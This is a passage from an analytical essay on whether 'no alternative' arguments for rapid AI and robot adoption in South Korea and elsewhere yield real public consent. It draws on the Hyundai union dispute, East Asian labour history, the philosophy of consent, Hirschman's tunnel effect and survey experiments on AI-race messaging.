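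So rivalry does rule out some terms, perhaps more each year, which is a reason to bargain early. But companies and governments under similar pressure have chosen quite different terms. When cheap imported oil made Japanese coal uncompetitive, for instance, Japan shut most of its mines but paid to retrain and resettle the miners. Germany has one of the highest robot densities outside East Asia, and its works councils have legal rights over how companies introduce new technology. In a 2021 study of German labour markets, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that workers in the industries with the most robots were *more* likely to stay with their employer, often in a different job. Firms adjusted by hiring fewer young people. This was still painful, but who lost out depended on people's choices as well as on the robots.

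Lee seems to agree that the terms are open. *To Hyundai Motor Union Opposing Robots* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) reports that at the same meeting he went on to ask for a serious discussion of a "basic society", his term for a system that prepares for a world in which few people own the machines and many cannot find work. He recalled that critics had called him a communist when he proposed it as mayor of Seongnam. If he thinks the country should debate how to share the gains from robots, he can't also think that rivalry has settled the question. He may have been wrong to treat the union as an obstacle to that debate, since it was asking to begin one about its own factories.

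Meanwhile employers are settling many of the terms alone. Lee Hyo-Sang (2026) reports in *When Atlas Enters the Factory, Is Korean Society Ready?* that only 1.5 per cent of call-centre agents surveyed by the Federation of Korean Trade Unions said that management and workers had held consultations about bringing in AI agents. Their employers thought they did not need to consult anyone about a tool that makes work more convenient. In November 2025 the national council of government, employers and unions published a paper on AI and the labour market that consisted of twelve questions and no answers, because the three sides had not yet held the discussions needed to answer them. One member of the presidential AI committee told Lee Hyo-Sang that AI was spreading faster than officials were discussing what to do about it. The government controls the pace of those discussions, so the gap is not only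 the result of outside pressure.

American companies and politicians have used competition with China to argue for particular AI policies. In 2025 the technology industry asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, quotes a trade body's claim that the moratorium was "important in the race against China" and a lobbyist's that a "fractured, state-by-state system" would slow the country down. China's progress may well be a reason for some national policy, but it doesn't show that the policy should be a moratorium on state regulation. A critic in a report carried by the news syndicator ArcaMax accepts that the competition is real but says that politicians use it "to unlock" measures that should be judged on their own merits, from faster construction permits to federal purchasing. South Korea's government made its own version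 of the argument when it said it would run the AI Basic Act as a law for promoting the industry, so as not to hinder start-ups.

If the terms of adoption are open, "we must adopt quickly" becomes the weaker claim "we must adopt before the loss becomes serious", which sets a deadline but leaves the schedule open to debate. Hyundai, by its own schedule, has two years before the first Atlas sorts parts in Georgia. The claim that "objecting is pointless" is also false, because objections are one way the terms improve. A defender can at most reply that objections take time, and that a country might miss the deadline if every affected group had a veto. That is a fair worry about vetoes, but it doesn't show that objecting is pointless.

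The Luddites are a poor example for Lee's argument. In 1811 and 1812, the English framework knitters among them smashed the machines of owners who cut pay rates or used untrained labour to make shoddy goods, and left other machines alone. The historian Eric Hobsbawm called this "collective bargaining by riot". Parliament responded by making machine-breaking a capital crime and sending in troops. Lee is right that the machines were adopted in the end, but the government helped set the terms.

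### Exports and survival

Earlier governments also used the pressure on their countries to justify the particular terms of their policies. Under Park Chung-hee, South Korean officials told the public that exports were the only way to live. They made the date in November 1964 when the year's exports passed $100 million a national holiday, Export Day, and Park chaired regular meetings at which ministers and businessmen reviewed the export figures. The pressure was real, since South Korea had few natural resources and American aid was falling.

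But the government added restrictions that no foreign buyer had demanded. In December 1971 a special law on national security made collective bargaining and strikes subject to official approval. The government was also failing to enforce protections that already existed. A year earlier Chun Tae-il, a 22-year-old garment worker in Seoul, had burned himself to death in a protest over working conditions. He was demanding that the authorities enforce the Labour Standards Act, which dated from 1953, rather than opposing sewing machines or economic growth.

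Singapore's leaders spoke of survival so persistently that the political scientist Chan Heng Chee called her 1971 book on the first years of independence *The Politics of Survival*. They had reason to worry. Malaysia had expelled Singapore in 1965, and in January 1968 Britain announced that it would close its military bases, which accounted for around a fifth of the economy. Later that year parliament changed the labour laws so that unions could no longer bargain over hiring, dismissal, promotion or transfers. The government reasoned that foreign investors would stay away if unions could interfere in these decisions, and investment did pour in. Perhaps some such law was necessary, but the British withdrawal did not by itself show that unions had to lose the right to bargain over dismissals. The language of survival made that policy seem as much a fact as the withdrawal.

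That language has lasted. In her May 2026 speech, Jasmin Lau at least separated the pressure from the terms, whereas Lee's cart metaphor combined them.

### Consent without an exit

People cannot opt out of some changes, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether they can still consent to them. John Locke thought that anyone who lives in a country, or merely travels on its roads, tacitly consents to its government. David Hume rejected this in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748). He asked whether a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can freely choose to leave his country. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and "must leap into the ocean, and perish, the moment he leaves her".

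Hume's image fits the citizen of a country that is adopting AI quickly rather well. His conclusion is less often quoted: the peasant must still obey, because the authority of governments rests on society's need for them and not on consent. A modern minister could similarly argue that fast adoption is justified because the country needs it, whether or not anyone agreed. That position would be coherent, but the minister would have to stop saying that the public has agreed. People's compliance is weaker evidence of their consent the more convincingly a government shows that they had no choice.

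The political philosopher Serena Olsaretti argues in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004) that a choice is non-voluntary when a person makes it *because* she has no acceptable alternative. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on some objective standard, such as whether it meets her basic needs, and not on her tastes. Olsaretti gives the example of two imaginary cities. Daisy's city is in the middle of a desert. She is free to leave but stays because she would die on the way, so she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy's city is surrounded by an electric fence that she could not get past, but she stays voluntarily because she has everything she wants and has no wish to leave.

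Olsaretti argued against Robert Nozick, who held that other people's actions make my choice involuntary only if they had no right to act as they did. Nozick's view would support the argument from necessity. Foreign carmakers have a right to buy robots and Hyundai has a right to compete with them, so by that standard a worker who accepts Atlas to keep his job does so voluntarily. Olsaretti replies that a person with only one tolerable option is in the same position however that came about.

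Her account also has an awkward consequence for governments, because it turns on people's reasons. Take a welder who rather likes the idea of a machine that does the heavy lifting, and who would have accepted it on its merits. Her president tells her for a year that she has no alternative, and she comes to accept the machine for that reason. She has made the same choice, but it is now closer to Daisy's than to Wendy's. (Whether this holds if the president was wrong, and she merely *believed* that she had no alternative, is a further question. It seems worse, if anything.)

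Wendy's case also shows that someone can stay voluntarily without consenting. She is content to stay, but nobody has asked her, and the fence would stop her if she changed her mind. Consent, as defined earlier, requires that she could have refused.

A natural reply is that people consent under necessity every day. A patient with a ruptured appendix has no acceptable alternative to surgery, so on Olsaretti's definition her choice is not voluntary. Yet no one thinks that the surgeon may skip the consent form or that her signature is worthless. She can still agree to the terms of her treatment, and she can ask who will operate, turn down a blood transfusion, or refuse to let students watch.

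This seems right, and it is why the claim about pace and terms matters so much. But the surgeon did not cause the patient's appendicitis. A highwayman who demands your money or your life also leaves you one acceptable option, and your agreement is worthless because he removed the alternatives himself and then profited from the result. It is therefore useful to ask of any no-alternative claim who removed the alternatives. Competition from Chinese carmakers is like the appendicitis. A law that forbids strikes is like the highwayman's threat, and so is a subsidy that a firm can get only by automating this year, if the government that wrote it then tells workers that it does not control the timetable.

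Consent to the terms means little unless people also have a real chance to turn one offer down and get another. Under the union's rule, Hyundai cannot bring in robots without an agreement, so it has to make an offer worth accepting. If the robots come whether or not the two sides agree, as the president describes it, the company need not offer anything. This may be why the union put its demand so starkly.

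### What the message does to public opinion

There is little evidence on whether telling people they have no choice makes them more willing to accept AI or only less likely to object. Most of the evidence is American, much of it comes from pollsters who are also advocates, and it more often concerns the argument that America must race China than the argument that AI is inevitable. Americans may also react differently from Singaporeans, because they live in the leading AI power and can imagine that their country sets the pace.

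Only one experiment has directly tested messages about an AI race, and it is old. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published the survey in 2019, and GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes it. Every respondent first read that analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read one of three short articles. The first quoted a security official and urged heavy investment to stay ahead, the second used Elon Musk to warn of catastrophic war, and the third used Stephen Hawking to appeal to common humanity. Only the Musk article made much difference, lowering agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent. The call to stay ahead had almost no effect. But the comparison group had also read about the arms race, so the experiment cannot show how the idea of a race affects people who had not been thinking about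 one.

The largest recent experiment tested messages closer to what East Asian ministers say. In late 2024 Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, showed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy either no message or one of three fictitious political speeches. The optimistic speech promised productivity, new jobs and policies to keep the country at the cutting edge. The pessimistic one predicted worse work and fewer jobs and promised a fair transition. The third mixed the two. Among people shown no message, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The optimistic speech lowered that by 2.6 percentage points, the pessimistic one raised it by 6.7, and the mixed one raised it by 4.0. So promising to stay at the cutting edge did little to reduce support for intervention, and even the mixed speech increased it.

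More worryingly, people who read the optimistic or the mixed speech were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition on AI, even though the mixed speech had increased support for intervention. About 43 per cent said they would sign a petition, but the experiment found that around 3 per cent did, and only 12 per cent of those signers chose the optimistic petition. A government that took the lack of petitions as agreement would have badly misjudged these people.

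Telling people that powerful AI is close seems to have even less effect. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment by Menon and Zhang with 2,440 American adults. Those who read that human-level AI could arrive within a few years expected automation a little sooner, but their views on policy barely changed. Specific praise for AI can shift opinion, however. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) found that Americans who were told AI would help the environment became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies.

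Surveys show that many Americans accept the premises of the race and reject the conclusion, though how many depends on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) found that 72 per cent rated American leadership at 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, and called this a resounding yes, although 6 is only one point above the middle. When Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) offered answers in words, 43 per cent called leadership extremely or very important and 22 per cent not too or not at all important. Pew's respondents also thought, by three to one, that China was already ahead, so they did not need to be told about the rival.

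*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April 2026 wanted stricter AI regulation even if it meant giving up the lead to China. A year earlier, the same firm had found a majority in favor of protecting America's lead, so voters cared about the competition but ranked it below regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) and *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) report similar results, but the institute campaigns for regulation, and a coalition of artists whose work AI threatens paid for the poll Jones reported.

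There is some contrary evidence. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, showed American voters an unattributed quotation from David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, which called for cutting red tape and doing everything possible to help American companies win. Some 35 per cent agreed and 21 per cent disagreed. A quotation praising AI as a moral obligation did worse, with 32 per cent agreeing and 31 per cent disagreeing. An older survey by America's New Majority Project, a Republican-aligned pollster, found that the prospect of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, though even then only a minority favoured rapid development. The argument that America must win therefore persuades some people, and works better than praise for AI, but it does not seem to produce a majority for going fast on whatever terms the companies propose.

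Politicians may overrate the argument because they hear it mostly from one another. Between 2017 and 2019, competition with other countries appeared in about 13 per cent of tweets about AI from members of Congress and about 4 per cent of those from the public, calculated from counts in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024).

The argument from necessity leaves out the possibility of an international agreement, which some people who worry about rival countries want. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups in which some conservative American men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement. Singapore or Taiwan could hardly bring about such an agreement alone, but South Korea, Japan and Taiwan make a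 large share of the world's chips and robots. Their governments rarely discuss this option with their own voters.

Evidence from East Asia itself is scarcer. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a seven-country experiment from December 2025 that included China. Respondents chose between packages of AI rules whose features varied at random, and on the whole they put safety before innovation. The estimate for China was in the same direction but narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.072). Trust in government made no difference to whether people wanted regulation, which gives little support to the idea that a trusted government can persuade its citizens to want less of it.

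The study that deals most directly with inevitability is qualitative. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) sorts attitudes in discussions of medical AI into exploratory, cautious, sceptical and resigned. The resigned people thought that drug companies, governments and financiers would decide, and one called adoption "inevitable as we progress as a civilization". They still had concerns about privacy and security, but they talked about adapting to the risks rather than reducing them. Their attitude fits the earlier definition of acquiescence almost exactly. The study cannot show that the belief in inevitability *caused* the resignation, since people who already feel powerless may find inevitability easy to believe.

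An experiment could separate the two, though nobody appears to have run one. Researchers would tell one group of Korean or Japanese workers that nobody can stop AI, tell a second that AI is coming but its terms are still open, and tell a third nothing. They would then measure how many workers in each group accept a specific AI system at work, and how many are still cooperating with it some months later.

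## Growth as a source of legitimacy

Governments that told their citizens there was no alternative usually also offered them something, most of all growth. Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in 1961 without winning an election, but he could promise that people who worked hard and kept quiet would be much better off within a decade or two. For most South Koreans, this came true. If rising incomes were enough to make people agree to hard and unequal change, ministers with a credible forecast that AI would raise incomes would need little else.

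### From rising incomes to a right to rule

In *Politics of Legitimacy*, the sociologist Dingxin Zhao argues that a state can justify its power by the values it upholds, by procedures such as competitive elections, or by its performance in providing public goods. Chalmers Johnson thought developmental states relied unusually heavily on achievement. In Johnson's later work, as *Economic Development and Authoritarianism* (List-Jensen, 2008) summarises it, people accept such a state for what it achieves, not for how it came to power, as long as they believe in the project.

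For growth to make a government legitimate, people have to see incomes rising and credit the government for it. Then they have to conclude that the government is fit to go on ruling, and accept particular decisions that hurt them because its decisions usually turn out well. Crediting the government for growth is shaky, since economists still dispute how much East Asia's governments contributed to it. Concluding that the government is therefore fit to rule confuses competence with the right to rule, which Margaret Levi treated as separate.

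This account also leaves out people whose incomes did not rise, or rose much more slowly than their neighbours'. It isn't obvious why they should put up with it.

### The tunnel effect

The economist Albert Hirschman explained their patience by comparing it to a traffic jam. *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973) describes a driver stuck in the left lane of a tunnel where both lanes go the same way and neither is moving. When the right lane starts to move, he feels much better even though he has not advanced, because he assumes the jam has broken and his turn is next. If only the right lane keeps moving, he begins to suspect foul play, and eventually he and others in his lane become angry enough to cross the double line between the lanes.

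Hirschman called this early cheerfulness the tunnel effect. People welcome others' success only as a sign that their own lives will improve, so the effect does not depend on generosity. Hirschman therefore compared tolerance of inequality to "a credit that falls due at a certain date". One of his examples was a 1961 survey of Rio de Janeiro's favelas. Nearly half the residents said their own lives had got worse in the past five years, and another three in ten had seen little change. Yet most thought industrial growth had benefited people like themselves, and they pointed to jobs that friends or other Brazilians had found.

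Michael Rothschild's appendix turns the story into a model. Suppose that one group's income stands still while another's grows at a steady rate *g*. After *t* years, the first group's well-being is

W(t) = W(0) + (β + k·e^(−ht))·g·t

Here β is how the group feels about the others' success in itself (negative if it is envious), *k* is how much the hope of sharing that success counts at the start, and *h* is how fast the hope fades. If the group feels neither envy nor goodwill (β = 0), its well-being rises until year 1/*h* and then falls. If hope fades by a little under a fifth each year, the peak comes after five years. A faster boom makes people more hopeful but does not delay the peak, so on these assumptions it gives the government no extra time. Envy brings the peak forward.

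In Hirschman's account, people can turn against the government in the middle of a boom, merely because they have waited too long for their share of the gains. Rulers don't see this coming because the easy early years have made them complacent. The sociologist James Davies, by contrast, thought revolutions broke out when a long improvement ended in a sudden downturn.

How long people will wait for their share of growth depends on whether they can imagine themselves in the place of those already benefiting. Hirschman thought this patience would be strong where people shared a language and a religion, and strongest after a war or revolution that everyone had lived through. Strong families help too, because parents will wait for their children's sake. South Korea in the 1960s had all of this. Patience would be weak where growth went mainly to one region or ethnic group, or to foreigners. By that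 reasoning Singapore, which relied on multinationals, should have had trouble. Its government did restrict unions, but it also gave people a share of growth through public housing, so they did not have to trust that they would benefit later.

Hirschman's next condition is a problem for every developmental state. People are patient when they put others' success down to luck and impatient when they put it down to favouritism, which they are more likely to do when a central authority makes the decisions. Park's officials decided which conglomerates received cheap credit. People who could see this while still waiting to benefit were unlikely to put the conglomerates' success down to luck.

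### Growth that was widely shared

Industrial drives in South Korea and Taiwan brought rapid income growth. List-Jensen reproduces World Bank figures showing that income per head grew by 7.1 per cent a year in South Korea and 7.0 per cent in Taiwan between 1965 and 1990, enough to multiply it about five and a half times. Dictatorship alone does not explain this growth. On the same list, income per head shrank by 2.2 per cent a year in Zaire, also a dictatorship, while democratic Botswana grew faster than either South Korea or Taiwan.

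| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head, 1965–90 | up 7.1% a year | up 7.0% a year |
| Real factory wages, 1965–90 | up about 8% a year | up about 6 or 7% a year |
| Gini coefficient | 0.34 in 1965, 0.39 in 1976, 0.34 in 1988 | 0.32 in 1964, 0.28 in 1980, 0.31 in 1990 |
| Farmland worked by tenants | about two-thirds in 1945, under a tenth by the early 1950s | about two-fifths in the late 1940s, about 15% by 1960 |

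Taiwan's incomes became more equal during most of its fast growth. South Korea's became less equal in the 1970s, when the government pushed credit into heavy industry, and more equal again in the 1980s. The surveys behind these figures probably missed many of the richest households and did not count gains from rising land prices, so Korean inequality was likely worse than they showed. Even so, inequality was probably higher in Brazil and Mexico, which also grew quickly in those decades and had Gini coefficients above 0.5.

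Land reform is a large part of the reason, and it came before the growth. The American military government in South Korea sold formerly Japanese farmland in 1948. Under a law of 1949, amended in 1950, the new republic bought holdings above about three hectares and sold them to the people farming them, at a price of one and a half times a year's crop, payable over five years. Taiwan capped rents at 37.5 per cent of the harvest in 1949, sold public land to farmers from 1951, and in 1953 made landlords sell most of what remained, paying them partly in bonds and partly in shares of state companies. Both governments feared communism, which had won over peasants in China with promises of land. Reform was also easier for the Kuomintang because its leaders, newly arrived from the mainland, owned almost none of the land they were redistributing.

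Economists disagree about how much the land reforms raised harvests, but the effect on fairness is clearer. The reforms removed a landlord class that might have blocked industrialisation, and they gave millions of families an asset before anyone asked them to be patient. When a neighbour's daughter found a factory job, a farmer who owned his field had some reason to think the system might work for him too. The generosity had limits, since Taiwan made farmers exchange rice for fertiliser on poor terms until the early 1970s.

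Kim, in *Modeling East Asian Welfare States by Bringing the State Back In*, describes a virtuous cycle of two "social contracts", in which growth with redistributive measures such as public schooling makes incomes fairer, and fairer incomes produce more growth. But Kim stresses that the consensus behind the cycle was between officials and firms, and left labour out. Workers received many of the benefits but had no part in setting the terms, so this was a contract only in a loose sense.

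### The case that workers were controlled

Some sociologists of labour doubt that workers consented at all. In *Beneath the Miracle* (1989), Frederic Deyo asked why unions in South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong were so weak when industry was growing so fast. He attributed this only partly to repression. The early export factories hired young women to sew clothes and assemble electronics, and most left within a few years to marry, so they had little reason to build a union. They worked under male supervisors in firms that used the language of family. Deyo thought employers and governments had organised production in ways that kept workers subordinate.

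Hagen Koo's *Korean Workers* (2001) focuses more on what workers felt. Koreans had contemptuous names for factory workers, roughly "factory girl" and "factory boy". Around 1980, women in Korean industry earned less than half of what men did, and the average factory week was over 50 hours. Koo argues that workers resented the humiliation as much as the pay. Because the police so often took the employer's side, a dispute with a foreman easily brought workers into conflict with the state.

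The controls were extensive. List-Jensen cites bans on industry-wide unions, rival unions and outside mediation, though the government imposed some of these only after Park's death. The Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) had agents in factories and classrooms. From 1975, an emergency decree made it a crime to criticise the *Yushin* ("renewal") constitution, which Park had introduced in 1972 and which allowed him to rule indefinitely.

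The timing of that constitution suggests that Park doubted growth had won the country over. In the 1971 presidential election, after nearly a decade of fast growth, he beat the opposition's Kim Dae-jung by only 53 per cent to 45, even with the state's support. The next year he abolished direct presidential elections. Park gave other reasons for the change, and *Changes in Military Rule* notes that many Koreans in the mid-1970s shared his alarm at communist victories in Indochina. Fear of the North may therefore account for some of the public quiet that both sides of this argument try to explain.

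### South Korea from 1979 to 1987

If growth had won people's consent, protest should follow economic trouble or disappointed hopes, and lifting controls on workers during a boom should make little difference. If the controls were all that kept workers from protesting, protest should increase when the controls weaken, whatever the economy is doing. South Korea's three crises in eight years help to distinguish these explanations.

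In August 1979 nearly 200 women from YH Trading, a bankrupt wig exporter, occupied the headquarters of the opposition party to protest against the factory's closure. Riot police stormed the building and one of the women died. The party's leader, Kim Young-sam, criticised the regime, and parliament expelled him in October. Students then marched in his home city, Busan, and in nearby Masan, and workers and shopkeepers joined them. The government sent in troops. On 26 October the head of the KCIA, who had quarrelled with Park's circle over how to handle the unrest, shot the president dead.

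Repression had not eased, so control alone can't explain why people protested in 1979. The economy was still growing, but prices were rising by nearly a fifth a year, small exporters were failing, and traders hated a new sales tax. The case could support both Davies and Hirschman, since there was a slowdown and a long wait.

In the spring of 1980 the economy was shrinking and controls had briefly weakened after Park's death. Labour disputes at least doubled, which we would expect under either explanation, so the increase does little to distinguish them. On 17 May General Chun Doo-hwan, who already controlled the army, extended martial law to the whole country, closed the universities and arrested Kim Dae-jung. Students in the south-western city of Kwangju protested the next day, and paratroopers beat and killed people in the streets. Bus and taxi drivers led a convoy towards the soldiers.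 Residents seized weapons, drove the army out and ran the city themselves for several days, until troops retook it on 27 May. Official counts put the dead at around 200, but many Koreans believe the true number was much higher.

Regional inequality probably deepened the anger in Kwangju, but it doesn't explain why the uprising happened. The inequality fits Hirschman's tunnel argument, which predicted that people would lose patience early where growth favoured one region. Park had put most of the new heavy industry in his own region, Gyeongsang, while Kwangju is in Jeolla, the home of Kim Dae-jung. However, the residents were demanding an end to martial law, and the soldiers' violence is enough to explain why bystanders joined the students. The previous year's protests had also begun in Busan and Masan, which are in Gyeongsang, the favoured region.

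The summer of 1987 is the best test of whether fast growth produced consent in South Korea. The economy was growing by more than 10 per cent a year, thanks to cheap oil, low interest rates and a strong yen that made Korean exports competitive. On 29 June, after weeks of mass protest, Chun's chosen successor, Roh Tae-woo, promised direct presidential elections. Strikes began in Ulsan within days and spread across the country. Between July and September there were more than 3,000 labour disputes, over ten times as many as in all of 1986, and more than a million workers took part.

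This strongly supports Deyo and Koo, because workers struck during a boom, once the risk of striking had fallen. The change in Korea's factories since the 1960s also fits Deyo's argument. The government's heavy-industry drive had replaced many short-stay young women with men who expected to spend their careers in huge shipyards and car plants, creating a workforce that was able to organise.

The strikers are harder to explain with the simple version of Hirschman's tunnel effect, since Hyundai's men were among the better-paid manual workers in the country and their incomes had been rising. But Hirschman also noticed that people whose incomes are rising can rebel if they still face barriers to status. The Ulsan workers' demands fit this surprisingly well. Besides higher pay and unions of their own choosing, they wanted the company to stop checking the length of their hair at the factory gate.

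The South Korean workers who went on strike in 1987 objected to the terms of industrialisation but not, on the whole, to industrialisation itself. Most disputes ended in a pay settlement, factory wages rose by roughly 20 per cent in 1988 and more in 1989, and union membership nearly doubled in three years. In the presidential election of December 1987, 37 per cent voted for Roh Tae-woo, a general who had helped Chun Doo-hwan seize power. He won only because Kim Young-sam and Kim Dae-jung split the opposition vote, but more than a third of voters is too many to attribute to fear.

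Many Koreans still admire Park. Kang (2016), in *Democratic performance and Park Chung-hee nostalgia in Korean democracy*, analysed a 2010 survey and found that people's life histories and their judgements of economic performance helped to explain the nostalgia. This is evidence that growth mattered to them, but weaker evidence that they consented at the time. People approve of a sacrifice more easily once they have seen its benefits, and those who sacrificed most may not be the ones who remember Park's rule fondly.

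*Seeds of Mobilization* argues that the military regimes relied on coercion but also successfully claimed legitimacy from growth, and the record supports this. The government kept its promise of higher incomes, but workers could not safely refuse its terms. When they later could, a great many stopped cooperating until the terms improved. So growth did not last as a basis for consent. It seems to have made people more patient, and repression hid how much of that patience had run out.

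### Failure and success both weaken it

The American political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in *The Third Wave* that authoritarian regimes came to depend almost entirely on performance for their legitimacy. Failure is then dangerous because the regime has nothing else to justify it, but success is dangerous too. Huntington (1991), in *Democracy's Third Wave*, listed both among the main causes of the transitions to democracy since 1974. Economic failure deprived dictators of their justification, while the growth of the 1960s had produced educated people and a large urban middle class. In South Korea in 1987, success endangered the regime. Office workers joined the June marches, and Chun could hardly tell them that the country was still too poor for elections.

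In The Strategist's *The dictator's two dilemmas*, Andrew Nathan suggests another way in which economic success can weaken a government's legitimacy. In surveys of 14 Asian countries between 2001 and 2016, people with traditional values tended to see their government as more legitimate, whether or not it was democratic. But governments promote modernisation to get good economic results, and he argues that this erodes those values.

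Democracies have some protection against economic failure, because voters can blame the government and keep the system. In Spain, unemployment rose from about 3 per cent in Franco's last years to 20 per cent in the early 1980s. Yet the share of Spaniards who thought democracy the best system for their country rose from 77 per cent in 1978 to 85 per cent in 1983, by which time they had voted in a new government. In December 1997, weeks after South Korea's government had asked the International Monetary Fund for a rescue, voters there elected Kim Dae-jung, whom Chun's military court had once sentenced to death. The economy shrank by about 5 per cent the next year, and a 1998 pact made layoffs easier, but democracy survived.

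The protection is only partial. CDDRL's *Democracy, Autocracy, and Performance Legitimacy* summarises research by Francis Fukuyama, Chris Dann and Beatriz Magaloni on 650,000 people, which found that satisfaction with democracy rises and falls with the economy. This does not contradict Huntington, because people can be dissatisfied with how democracy is working and still support having it. But it suggests that elected governments can't rely on procedure alone for very long.

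### The chip boom and President Lee's ratings

South Korea's president is unpopular in 2026 despite record chip exports. *Lee's approval rating sinks to lowest point since taking office* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Gallup Korea put Lee Jae-myung's approval at 51 per cent in late June, then the lowest of his term. By mid-September it had fallen to 37 per cent. *Lee's approval rating falls back to 40% after 2-week rise* (The Korea Herald, 2026) reports 40 per cent approval and 50 per cent disapproval in the first week of December.

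AI is not among the main reasons Lee's critics give for disapproving of him. In September, 24 per cent of them named his real estate policies, 16 per cent his appointments (he had just made a controversial cabinet reshuffle) and 10 per cent the economy and livelihoods, according to The Korea Times' *Lee's approval rating dips to record low of 38%* (2026). In December the economy and livelihoods led with 18 per cent, and real estate had 17. Press reports give only the most common answers, so some respondents may have mentioned AI, and "livelihoods" could include worries about automation. But these polls do not show that Koreans have turned against Lee because of AI. Nor does his unpopularity show that they reject his right to govern, a distinction Huntington's voters made.

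In December polling, 25 per cent of people who approved of Lee gave diplomacy as the reason, and only 13 per cent gave the economy and livelihoods. About 5 per cent of all adults approved of him because of the economy, and about 9 per cent disapproved because of it. A historic export boom has therefore not won him much approval on economic grounds.

Lee's answer is that people need more time. On 29 November he told reporters that he would not choose policies to raise his ratings, and that the government had three and a half years left in which people could come to feel the changes it had made (임, 2026, *李대통령 "우리에겐 12척 배가 아니라 3년 6개월이 남았다"*). In Hirschman's terms, he was asking for an extension of credit. He also acknowledged that results on jobs were hard to achieve.

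The biggest difference from Park's era may be that the growing industry employs so few people. Manufacturing employed about 8 per cent of Korean workers in 1963 and more than a quarter by the late 1980s, so a cousin's factory job was a sign that others could get one. The chip industry employs at most about 1 per cent of workers. A café owner who hears about the bonuses at Samsung learns very little about her own prospects. Sharing the money more directly, for instance through cash payments from AI revenue, would not by itself show her what work her children will do. Hirschman also described the tunnel effect in reverse, in which a neighbour who loses his job makes everyone around him fear for theirs. If call-centre staff lose their jobs to AI while chipmakers get richer, Koreans will see others getting ahead while their own prospects worsen.

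## Job guarantees in exchange for new machinery

People who doubt they will benefit from growth may still cooperate with a new machine if they know they will not lose their jobs to it. Japanese employers began to make this promise in 1955, and for about 35 years the large companies mostly kept it. Hyundai Motor's union asked for a similar promise in its 2026 pay talks, before the company's humanoid robots arrive.

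### Japan's bargain of 1955

By the mid-1950s Japan's economy had recovered from the war, but output per head was only 11 per cent of the American level and the country imported more than it exported. Managers wanted modern machinery, but workers had reason to fear it. Employers and the government had set out to cut about 490,000 jobs in 1949 alone, and years of strikes had followed. According to Ebisuno, in *Labor-Management Relations during High Economic Growth*, both sides wanted to end the conflict because it was wearing them down.

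In March 1955 business associations, with American encouragement, set up the Japan Productivity Center and brought in union leaders and academics. The centre published three guiding principles:

1. Higher productivity increases employment in the end. If it creates surplus workers in the meantime, government and business should prevent job losses as far as possible, for example by moving people to other work.
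2. Labour and management in each company should study and discuss together how to raise productivity.
3. Managers, workers and consumers should share the gains fairly, as the state of the economy allows.

The first principle was weaker than its reputation. It bound employers only "as far as possible" and specified no amount, date or named group of workers, so it was too vague for anyone to break. Later leaders described it in firmer terms. Half a century on, the centre's president, Taniguchi, summarised it in *The Productivity Movement in Japan* as "job security and expansion of employment".

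Japan's unions disagreed about whether to join the productivity movement. Sohyo, the largest federation, refused at first because it saw the movement as a managers' campaign to make people work harder. The smaller and more moderate Sodomei took part on eight conditions. It wanted the movement to improve real wages and working conditions, not just profits, and it wanted employers and the government to take effective steps against job losses. Over the following decade, many company-level unions affiliated with Sohyo joined anyway.

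Some unions had seen what could happen to a union that refused. In 1953 Nissan locked out a militant union for months and then dealt with a friendlier one that had formed during the dispute. Other companies also encouraged second unions, and the long strike at the Miike coal mine in 1960 ended in defeat for the strikers. Some of the unions that made the bargain work in the 1960s were therefore ones that employers had allowed to survive.

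### Why growth made the promise affordable

A company that buys machines to produce more with fewer people can still guarantee everyone's job at little cost, as long as sales growth and departures together roughly keep up with productivity growth. Suppose new equipment raises output per worker by 10 per cent a year at a plant with 1,000 workers. If sales grow by 12 per cent, the plant needs 1,018 workers, and the guarantee costs nothing. If sales grow by only 3 per cent, it needs 936. Even if 40 people retire or resign that year, the company has 24 too many and must find them other work or pay them for doing little.

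Japan's economy grew by about 10 per cent a year until 1973, so large companies were usually in the first position. Ebisuno thinks they also worked to stay there. They cut prices to win market share, and they could accept lower profits because friendly banks and business partners held much of their stock and did not press for quick returns. Rising wages gave workers the money to buy what the factories made. Between 1960 and 1965 the share of urban households with a refrigerator rose from 16 to 69 per cent. Kohei Goshi, a director of the centre, told people to fatten the chicken before gathering the eggs.

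### How companies made it credible

The three principles were not binding, so workers' confidence had to come from what companies did. Their most visible step was to consult workers. Kato (2003), in *The Recent Transformation of Participatory Employment Practices in Japan*, reports that about 38 per cent of listed firms had a standing committee of managers and employee representatives in 1960, about 60 per cent in 1970 and 80 per cent in 1992. The committees met almost monthly and discussed anything from business strategy to sports clubs.

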